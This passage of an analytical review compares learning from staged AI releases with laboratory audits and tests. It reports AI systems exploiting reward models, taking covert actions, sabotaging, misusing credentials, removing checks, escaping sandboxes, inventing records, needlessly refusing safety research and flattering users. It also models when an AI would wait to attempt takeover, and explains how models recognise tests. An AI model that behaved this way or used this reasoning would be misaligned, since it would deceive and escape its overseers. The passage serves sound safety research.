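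False alarms also become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. If a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms in a million conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has an expected count of only 0.1 in the same million. A laboratory can at least plant known failures among its test conversations to measure *s* and the false-alarm rate before anyone relies on either figure.

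### How other fields deal with rare failures

Drug regulators say roughly how rare a harm must be before trials are likely to miss it. The international guideline ICH E1 (1994), which covers long-term drugs for conditions that are not life-threatening, calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including 100 for at least a year. It notes that if none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%, which follows from the rule of three. For 1,500 people, the same rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 500. Regulators approve a drug only if its benefits outweigh the risks seen so far, and they monitor it afterwards for risks the trials missed.

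Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. They concluded that test driving alone could not show this before release, and recommended combining it with other methods of testing and rules that change as evidence arrives. American federal law does not require such proof, and manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the safety standards. California also requires permits in stages, first for tests with a safety driver, then for driverless tests, and then for public service.

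Aviation sets the strictest target, usually requiring that a failure that could destroy an airliner occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that a billion hours is over 100,000 years, and argued that testing could not establish such a low failure rate for software. They advised designers to rely less on the software. Certification authorities require evidence about how engineers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the software, rather than a measured failure rate, and the aircraft has backups for when a component fails. A developer of language models can supply backups, such as permissions and monitors, but has much less to offer as a specification, because no engineer wrote the model's behaviour line by line.

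Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rule that applies to staged release. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for a certain time without failing, should expect only about even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. A million conversations without a failure therefore give about even odds that the next million will have none, but only about one chance in 1,000 that the next billion will have none. So a developer who doubles the number of users at each stage takes a moderate risk each time, provided that the new users resemble the old ones and that people can recover from the failure if it happens.

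## Theory: when learning from release breaks down

Iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a model in stages, depends on the developer being able to recover from the failures at each stage. A failure has to occur, someone has to notice it, and the developer has to understand its cause and correct it before it does unacceptable harm. A rare failure may not occur until millions of people use the model, but even a failure that happens every day can go unnoticed, be misunderstood, or be corrected too late.

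John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, collected reasons why learning from release can break down in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He accepts that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works well in most technical fields. If it works for AI too, he thinks people will probably survive AI, so he worries mostly about worlds where it doesn't. Two of the reasons were already familiar when he wrote. Abilities might jump so suddenly that the first version of a new system has to be right, and a model might behave well in order to deceive its overseers. Most of the essay covers simpler problems, some of which also affect weak models.

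### Training that hides the problem

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers a bonus for every change that reduces the error messages on the manager's dashboard. The developers soon stop the program from reporting its errors. The program fails as often as before, but silently, and it gets worse over time because nobody sees what to fix.

Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect. Raters reward responses that look good to them, so training removes the faults they see and favours those they systematically overlook. This can happen without the model intending it. He called RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it was the only one he knew of that makes problems harder to see. He expects a developer to find a problem, train the model until the problem no longer shows, and wrongly conclude that it is fixed.

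This argument works best when the same people, or the same automated judge, both train the model and check it. The executive misses problems because the dashboard is the only source of information, but a customer whose files have vanished will still complain. Release has the advantage of adding observers who took no part in training. A developer loses some of that advantage by also training on those observers' ratings. OpenAI did this with a 2025 update of GPT-4o that turned out sycophantic, flattering users at the expense of the truth.

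### Questions nobody asks, and harms that come slowly

Noticing a failure also requires some idea of what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online. Nobody asked the model whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, although it would have said yes. Among millions of owners, somebody will work this out, so wide use reveals the danger only after the plans have spread.

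Asking an AI which questions to ask may not help. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger run water through a heap of dung and mix the residue with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and to find out he would have to make explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. The example is less hopeless than Wentworth suggests, because the lord could settle the matter fairly safely by lighting a pinch of the powder from a distance. Small experiments like this one fail only when the harm needs a larger scale or more time to appear.

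Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its damage appeared only after decades of large-scale use. Neither a laboratory test of the fuel nor a staged release with a few months between stages would have revealed it. However, doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, so someone who considered the ingredients could have asked whether the fuel would harm people. Wentworth suggests that a technology might slowly make people more stupid or aggressive in a similar way, though he does not call this story likely. A developer looking for such an effect from a language model would have to follow the same users for years, and would probably replace the model several times in that period.

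### Persuading someone and helping them

Even a quick and thorough feedback loop can correct a model towards the wrong standard. Wentworth supports this point by quoting Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano compares persuading a man to vote for a candidate with helping him decide whether he should. Anyone can learn to persuade by trial and error, since the vote shows which attempts worked. But no quick result can show whether the vote helped to bring about the society the man wants. Data still help with the second task, but only someone who understands why an action leads to good outcomes can interpret them.

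Reported satisfaction can differ from a good life in the same way, and a fall in reported crime can differ from a fall in crime. In each pair, the first quantity is easier to measure and serves as a proxy for what people care about. A proxy may follow its target closely at first, then diverge as people optimize for it more strongly. Police who want fewer reported crimes can prevent crimes, but they can also discourage people from reporting them. Christiano expects people to notice such problems and improve their proxies for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to keep up.

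This weakens the claim that a developer must release a model to learn what people want. Use shows what people choose, how long they stay and what they rate highly. If these measures are a poor guide to people's interests, a developer who collects more conversations will only measure the wrong thing more precisely. Interviews, delayed follow-up and expert advice can supply part of what is missing, and they require contact with people but not necessarily a general release.

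### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more drastic argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argues that at some level of ability a misaligned AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake, so developers must succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and writes that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

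Whatever developers know about alignment at that moment will come from systems too weak to kill them. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why this knowledge may not carry over to a more capable system. Such a system has options that weaker ones lacked, some problems may return after an early patch has suppressed them, and others appear only at high levels of ability. One of these late problems is a system deliberately changing its outward behaviour to look aligned. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem is typical in when it appears, about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after it. Developers could try to produce late problems early and study them, but they would have to predict which ones to produce, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work later.

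Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide time into Before, when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. Their companion page, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, says that developers must align the AI Before and have the alignment hold After, without a thorough test in "the real conditions that matter". They compare this to testing whether a colleague would abuse power over a country by making him the mock dictator of a town, where he knows that people are watching and can still throw him out.

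The claim that weaker systems teach nothing is much stronger than the claim that the first critical try must succeed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sliding between the two. He accepted the weaker claim, but expected researchers to learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures. *AGI Ruin* supports Yudkowsky here, since it says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems. Yudkowsky repeated this in 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where his main example is the Mars Observer probe. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the physics and could test equipment on the ground, but it still lost contact with the probe three days before arrival, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and built up during the 11-month flight.

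The disagreement is therefore about how much carries over. A commenter under the 2026 essay pointed this out and added that the essay's arguments can't settle the amount. The space analogies can't settle it either. Viking 1 landed on Mars and worked there for six years, so engineers do sometimes get a first attempt right. Yudkowsky would answer that Viking's engineers understood their machine far better than anyone understands a language model. That is a good reason to expect less to carry over, but it doesn't show how much less.

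Christiano has a different worry about iteration, which is that companies will fix the failures that bother customers and put off deeper problems. People usually fix technical problems because failures force them to, but he thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the task much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

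### What continuous progress would guarantee

OpenAI recognises that its case for learning from deployment depends on its expectation of gradual progress. It compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected a sudden leap saw the release as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

Gradual progress can still be too fast for developers to correct failures in time. In a 2025 discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher who defends the continuous view says that the length of tasks models can complete roughly quadruples every year, citing measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. At that rate, a developer who takes six months to notice, understand and correct a failure will be applying the lesson to models that handle tasks twice as long.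 Yudkowsky makes the same point with the German invasion of France in 1940, when battalions crossed the border one after another but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first and the last.

A smooth rise in ability also does not guarantee a smooth change in behaviour. Suppose that a model gains *G* if it gets away with some forbidden action and loses *L* if people stop it, and let *a* be its chance of success. A model that weighs the two will act only when *aG* exceeds (1 − *a*)*L*, which means when

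*a > L / (G + L)*

If getting caught is nine times as bad for a model as success is good, misbehaving is worthwhile for it only when its chance of success is at least 90%. That chance could rise from 10% to 89% over several releases without a single attempt, so the people watching would see only good behaviour. Once the chance reached 90%, the model's first attempt would succeed nine times out of ten.

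The researcher in the 2025 discussion finds this pattern very unlikely, because a model with covert goals would have to wait for a later generation and hide perfectly while still failing at other tasks. He expects the tendency to act covertly to change gradually from model to model, so that increasingly large failures appear in real use long before one could kill everyone. If people miss these warnings, he says, they will have had many chances to act and missed them all. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which was the sort of serious, visible but survivable failure he expected.

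His opponents in the thread reply that the developer may learn to suppress the failures it can see, but can't fully test whether it has also removed the others until an AI is able to take over. They add that people may explain the warnings away, which he concedes. One participant noted that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try to take over anyway, because it expects a more powerful AI to replace it, and that attempt would give people a warning. So continuity helps most if misaligned models are impatient or bad at judging their chances.

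### What a lesson costs

Whether a release is worth its risks depends on how much harm occurs before a failure is corrected and how much the correction then prevents. Suppose a service handles 1 million conversations a day, and a mild failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, costing the user a dollar each time. One affected user in 100 reports it, the developer acts after ten reports, and the repair takes a week. On average, the failure affects 1,000 users in the day before the developer acts and 7,000 more during the repair, for a total cost of $8,000. Uncorrected, it would have cost users $365,000 in a year, so the correction prevents about 45 times as much harm as occurs before the repair is finished.

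Suppose that once in a billion conversations the model gives someone a method for making a weapon, the person posts it online, and the result is $1 billion of damage. In a year of 365 million conversations, the chance of this happening at least once is about 31%, and the expected harm is about $306 million. If it happens, the developer learns of the problem too late to prevent the damage, because it can withdraw the model but not the method. It may still use what it learns to protect other secrets. If it doesn't happen, the developer learns almost nothing, because it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 120 million, a limit eight times the true rate.

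Near misses can rescue the loop. If a model makes repeated attempts at something irreversible, each attempt succeeds with probability *a*, and the developer notices a failed attempt with probability *s* and then fixes the problem for good, the chance that the harm comes before the warning is

*a / (a + (1 − a)s)*

If a model makes clumsy attempts that each succeed 1% of the time, and the developer notices one failed attempt in ten, the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer notices a failed one is about 9%. If the model waits until it has a 90% chance of success, that figure rises to 99%. Even a developer who noticed every failed attempt would be too late nine times out of ten. Whether models would wait like this therefore matters far more here than the quality of the monitoring.

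### Creating the conditions for iteration

Wentworth concludes that researchers should mostly prepare for worlds in which iteration fails. Some alignment researchers reply that developers can influence whether it fails. They argue that scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experiments, so trying to solve alignment without them is unlikely to work. It may be easier to build better containment, increase models' abilities in smaller steps and find ways to inspect their internal workings, so that developers can notice and survive more failures.

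They also have an answer to the problem of training until the tests show no faults. Statisticians call a version of this problem multiple comparisons. If a developer tries 20 useless fixes, and each has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Making the test stricter, so that each useless fix has only a 0.25% chance of passing, brings this back to about 5%. The developer can also set aside some tests and never train against them. These measures protect against luck and overfitting to known tests, but not against a fault that every test misses. They also take time, and competing companies may be unwilling to wait.

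Limited release is another way to make failures survivable. The table shows limited release for the mild failure above. The chosen testers have as many conversations as the random 1% of users, but they report every failure.

| Who uses the model | Days until the developer acts | Failures before that | Failures during the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
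| A random 1% of users | 100 | 1,000 | 70 | 1,070 |
| Chosen testers | 1 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

A smaller audience spreads the failures over more time and limits the harm done while the problem is being fixed, but it takes just as many failures to produce ten reports. Better reporting makes a larger difference, provided that the testers meet the failure as often as ordinary users would.

For the weapon method, restricting the model to 1% of users cuts the yearly risk from 31% to about 0.4%, but it provides so little evidence that the risk of general release remains almost as uncertain as before. Withdrawing a model helps only if that stops the harm. The means of correction can also fail. In 1982 NASA sent Viking 1 a software update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the probe could receive no further corrections.

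Max Harms tried to estimate how iteration would go under favourable conditions in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines an AI of roughly human ability running as a thousand or more copies, with cautious overseers, strong security and specialists inspecting its thoughts. Developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, but the training is imperfect. Harms groups Wentworth's concerns into three and gives his guess at the chance that each brings disaster: 25% for a jump in ability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for. Treating them as independent, he gets

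*0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%*

as the chance of success. He thinks that nobody should try this, but that it isn't certain to fail. The figure is a guess, and the factors are unlikely to be independent, since a jump in ability would also make deception easier. Its use is to show how quickly moderate risks multiply, even for a team much more careful than one in a commercial race.

Harms hopes that an AI trained to be corrigible would search its own mind for faults and report them. Wentworth replied under the essay that training can reward only the appearance of such a search, which may be easier to produce than a real one. Another reply says that fields make progress on such problems when enough customers can recognise a bad product. By that argument, release helps with faults that users can judge, such as a broken program, but does little for those they can't.

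### The same obstacles in the laboratory

These problems don't make the laboratory a safe alternative. Paid raters overlook faults just as users do, so RLHF can hide problems before anyone outside the company sees the model. Testers can also forget to ask the right question or choose a misleading proxy. Harms that take decades to appear are even harder to find in a test that lasts weeks than after release.

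Laboratory iteration also fails when a model behaves well for strategic reasons. Harms uses the example of a beaver that builds its dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, so that an observer learns something about what the beaver wants. The beaver doesn't know that anyone is testing it, but a model may recognise a test and behave accordingly. If developers correct only what they catch, they may make the model better at recognising tests. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a related difficulty as the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before giving them power over him. Even a model that behaves well without pretending might change once it had power, and neither a simulated opportunity nor a limited release offers quite the same temptation.

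A failed attempt in the laboratory usually does less harm than one after release, and researchers can build models with known faults to see whether their methods find them. Christiano expects this kind of work to reveal a lot about deception before it becomes lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their companion page that developers should not rush to push AI as far as it will go, and that no government should let them. They don't conclude from their argument that developers should do more testing before release.

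## Laboratory experiments: what tests and audits catch, and what they miss

In a laboratory, testers can stage a situation that ordinary use would produce once in millions of conversations, watch what a model does, and repeat the test with one detail changed. If the model deletes a customer's records, no real customer loses anything. Testers can also compare ten models in the same situation, which live use rarely allows because each model has different users and tasks. The developer can act on the results before the model reaches the public, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

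Such tests used to cover few situations because people had to write every scenario, play the user and read the results. AI models can now do most of this work.

### How an automated audit works

Anthropic published its auditing tool Petri as free software in October 2025. An audit of a model, the target, runs as follows.

1. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. For example, the target works in a company's accounts department and comes across signs of fraud.
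2. Another model, the auditor, sets the scene. It writes the target's opening instructions, plays the user, and invents tools such as an email account or a payment system.
3. The target responds. When it uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so an email that the target sends goes nowhere.
4. The auditor reads the response and decides what to do next. It can press the target further, or return to an earlier point and try a different approach.
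5. A third model, the judge, reads the whole transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and helping with misuse. The researcher then reads the transcripts with the worst scores.

In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the least worrying. Some models tried to report their employers for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding to the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than to any actual harm. Few real users would create that situation, but the way the models made this decision could matter in a more serious case.

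Like red-teaming, Petri looks for failures in chosen scenarios, so its scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves in use. The auditor and the judge are also language models, and if they share a blind spot with the target, the audit will miss any failures there.

The invented tools cause a more practical problem when a model works on software, because it may open dozens of files and the auditor has to make up contents that agree with one another. Researchers have since extended Petri for coding agents, which are models that carry out long programming tasks. They asked several models to tell the new version's transcripts of ordinary tasks from records of real coding sessions, and the models did hardly better than chance. The researchers then gave four Anthropic and OpenAI models chances to sabotage safety research. None did, although two often refused the work. Refusal is much less alarming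 than sabotage, but it would still be a problem for a developer who relied on these models for safety research.

### Looking for a flaw that someone has planted

An audit that finds nothing may mean the model is sound or the audit is poor. To tell these apart, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

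The researchers first trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed errors in the reward models that developers use for RLHF. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors, and it also began exploiting others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggested that the model had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

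Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing nothing beforehand about its hidden objective or its training. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training documents, prompted the model to behave in ways that gave clues to the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

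This is probably the best experimental evidence for the laboratory side. Users are in the position of the fourth team. They will find more strange behaviour because there are far more of them, but a user who gets chocolate in a curry recipe has little chance of guessing why. Someone with the training data can search it for chocolate. Knowing the cause also helps a developer predict what else the model will do.

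However, the experiment had only four teams. If each team with full access had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed about one time in 20. With a single team on restricted access, the experiment also can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The teams knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, so they had reason to keep looking when their first searches found nothing. A planted flaw also leaves clear evidence, in this case documents that describe it, while a flaw that arises by accident from millions of unrelated examples may leave nothing comparable to search for.

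### When a rival does the testing

A developer may have blind spots about its own models, and it has commercial reasons not to search too thoroughly for problems. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the models' usual external safeguards, so the results show the models' own tendencies, which may differ from what customers would have seen.

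Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, were at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy.

In OpenAI's tests, Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best reasoning models at keeping secret their system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model before a conversation starts. They did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But in one jailbreak scenario Claude did better with its reasoning switched off, and in another it matched OpenAI's o3 after OpenAI corrected for its automatic grader's mistakes. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI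 took this as a sign that the models were aware of their own uncertainty, but said the refusals made them less useful.

The refusal result shows how much a model's ranking depends on what a test rewards. A laboratory that counts only false statements will prefer a model that declines to answer, while one that counts only correct answers will prefer a model that guesses. People who use the models for work might want a balance between the two, and more testing won't settle which balance is right, because that depends on what they value. The grader's mistakes, a more ordinary problem, can make one model look worse than another that performs equally well.

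GPT-4o had been in public use, with a huge audience, for more than a year when Anthropic tested it, and it still helped with misuse. That counts against the idea that release alone corrects a model. But the exercise provides little evidence about whether laboratories catch failures before release, since all the models tested were already out.

### Repairing known failures

Once testers can produce a failure on demand, they can try remedies and measure which ones work. AI models now help with this. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports that AI systems working as researchers mitigated all ten of their target failures.

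Ten out of ten is an impressive result, although it would still occur about one time in 20 if the true success rate were only 74%. How the ten failures were chosen matters more than their number, because somebody had already noticed each one and described it well enough to make it a target. An automated researcher can't target a failure that nobody has identified. If such systems become cheap and dependable, developers will repair known failures much faster, and a larger share of the remaining harm will come from failures they haven't found. The experiment therefore strengthens the case for fixing known failures in the laboratory, but provides almost no evidence about whether new ones can be discovered there.

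A remedy can still work in cases beyond those that prompted it. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read written principles and reason about them before it acts. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

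The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the tests covered 26 set-ups and more than 180 environments, and went well beyond the situations used in training. So the models had learned more than a list of forbidden acts. But the researchers had defined covert action in advance, and reducing it doesn't show that the training would also have reduced other kinds of failure.

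The same researchers also tested the alignment training on a model they had deliberately given the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". The training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought the sabotage back. In a separate experiment, they further trained a model that had been through the safety training, this time for performance alone, and it deceived more often again. A developer that continues training a model after testing and repairing it has to repeat the tests, because the earlier results are for the model as it was before the further training.

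Audits are better than fixed tests at catching failures that no one has named, because an auditor can explore freely and a judge can flag a transcript that looks wrong without naming the fault. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. They checked this in hindsight, on a single and fairly common behaviour, and call it only limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

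### Three ways to measure whether a model recognises a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real work. That may be false if the model recognizes that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

The exercise described earlier, in which a separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled finished transcripts as tests or real use, measured detection capability, or whether a model can tell the two apart when asked. For verbalised awareness, a monitor checked whether the reasoning that the tested model wrote before answering explicitly mentioned an evaluation. For metagaming, another monitor looked for reasoning about the oversight process, such as how someone would grade the work.

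| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection capability | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Verbalised awareness | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, which explains much of the striking result in the first row. Its mistakes on real conversations are also understandable, since most involved students asking for help with assignments or people casually trying out what the model could do.

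Alignment tests give more cause for concern, because they are designed to show how a model behaves when it might be tempted. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of them, and the monitors flagged it as affecting the model's decisions more often than they did in simulated conversations.

OpenAI uses the term metagaming for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario of the task, whether in training, testing or use. A programmer harmlessly does something similar when wondering what a reviewer will want to see. OpenAI says that metagaming is not harmful in itself, but that a model would need this kind of reasoning to get around its safeguards.

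### How evaluation awareness has grown

Testers first noticed from models' reasoning that the models sometimes suspected they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an earlier model that remarked in 1% or 2% of cases that the situation might be a test of whether it would stray from its goal. Signs of this suspicion were considerably stronger in o3, and some of the alignment training at least doubled them.

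In at least one open model, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, doesn't seem to produce awareness of being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* checks the model at five points during pretraining, with eight responses to each of 444 safety prompts, and finds negligible verbalised awareness throughout. OpenAI saw metagaming rise during some later reinforcement learning that focused on ability, so a developer can increase it without trying to. The rise appeared in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests.

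Evaluation awareness has also begun to spoil particular evaluations. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and said it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, partly because its evaluation awareness was so strong. Later in the year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz says that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without putting it into words. He infers that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes its approach. That is a guess from a short trend, but unspoken awareness does weaken two of the three measures, because they depend on what the model writes down.

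### When recognition changes the result

A model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise. To distort a result, recognition has to be more common in tests than in use, and it has to change what the model does. Let *a* be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, *b* the share of real conversations that it takes for tests, *f₁* its misbehaviour rate when it thinks it is in a test, and *f₀* its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

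*test rate − real rate = (a − b)(f₁ − f₀)*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations normally and 0.2% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises tests as often as the detector did (98.9% of tests and 5.38% of real conversations), the tests will show a rate of 0.21%, less than a quarter of the real rate of 0.96%. If it recognises them only as often as it says so (at most 26.8% of tests and 0.018% of real conversations), the tests will show 0.79% against a real rate of 1%. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on whether a model that can recognise a test normally does so, which the three measures don't establish.

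The scheming study edited the models' reasoning to test whether recognising a test changes their behaviour. Removing statements that the situation was a test made covert actions more common, and adding such statements made them rarer. The alignment training had also made the models mention testing more often, so some of the thirtyfold improvement may have come from models becoming better at noticing tests, as OpenAI acknowledges.

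In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved worse in evaluations than in production, the opposite of what most people expect.

Their study, done at OpenAI, covered six models in long tasks where a model meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. They compared results from a safety test about respecting warnings with similar moments in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in the Codex records. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gaps at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

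Hsu and Arnesen think the models often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Developers also test models for resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of a model that reads it. A model that expects such a test can mistake a genuine warning in a file for an injected instruction, which it would be right to ignore. Models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting injected instructions.

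These figures alone could mislead, because a hard case might produce both a wrong guess and a bad decision. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Saying that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective and naming a wrong one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The models' beliefs about what the examiner wanted therefore affected their behaviour.

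The formula supports this reading. A model's verbalised awareness can have differed by at most 79 points between the test and real use, which is the distance between the highest test figure and the lowest figure from real use. For awareness alone to produce the largest gap, it would have to lower a model's success rate by at least 47 points, and the researchers would very likely have noticed an effect that large when they announced the test.

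A model's guess about the objective might also explain why the two studies had opposite results. In a test of covert action, a model that suspects it is being tested can easily infer that the examiner wants honesty, and acting on that guess makes it look better. In the warnings test, models often guessed the objective wrong. The studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is only plausible.

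Hsu and Arnesen studied only six models and matched the test cases to real ones only approximately. Test writers also tend to pick difficult cases, which may account for part of the gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, summarizes the study as finding that models with high metagaming rates respect warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. This compares each model's real work with its own test results, so it doesn't mean that models which reason more about oversight behave better than other models. In fact, the gaps were largest for models that most often stated a wrong objective.

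Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real work, so a developer could use it to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either would ignore a warning. A test that makes models look worse than they are may do more than delay a release. A developer that responds by training the model until it passes may mostly be teaching it what the test is about.

### Making tests harder to recognise

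Building a test from real work can remove the signs that it is a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, all three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in actual use. Sheahan and Carroll argue that outside testers without private records can use public conversations as a partial substitute.

Tasks with tools are harder to reproduce, because the files and services that the first model used may have changed. Testers also can't let the unreleased model work on live systems, because it might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work in Codex. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies, and read-only access to network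 services. A judge then saw a real continuation next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

That is about as good as a simulation can be against one judge, GPT-5.4. In December OpenAI warned that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can still reveal a test, and that a new generation of models may easily see through an environment that looked realistic to the previous one. Developers will have to keep rebuilding such tests and checking them against live use, so even the most realistic laboratory test depends on some deployment to show that it still works.

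### How OpenAI compares its sources of evidence

OpenAI's December article describes its fixed tests, observation and audits in more detail. The fixed tests for GPT-6.2 cover failures such as bypassing restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, exceeding permissions, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents.

Observation covers a wider range of tasks, but users and tasks change, which makes models hard to compare. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents the developer from learning what the model would have done next. OpenAI's internal use reflects the way its researchers work, so it may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when used in a hospital or a bank.

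OpenAI audits models by giving AI agents a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. The agents change the task or its surroundings, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests, and also uses findings to check whether its safeguards would have caught the behaviour.

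These failures are serious, and finding them in an audit is far better than having a customer find them. OpenAI doesn't say how much searching each one took, so they could be common or very rare. It wants to make audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If a failure would be intolerable even once, producing it in an audit may be reason enough to stop. For other failures, someone still has to find out how often real work creates the conditions the auditor set up.

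## Case reports: failures found after release and failures that stopped one

An audit prevents harm only if the developer runs it and acts on what it finds. Accounts of particular releases show whether developers did both. They also provide evidence about whether a test could have caught the failures that people found after release, which is one of the predictions that divide the two sides.

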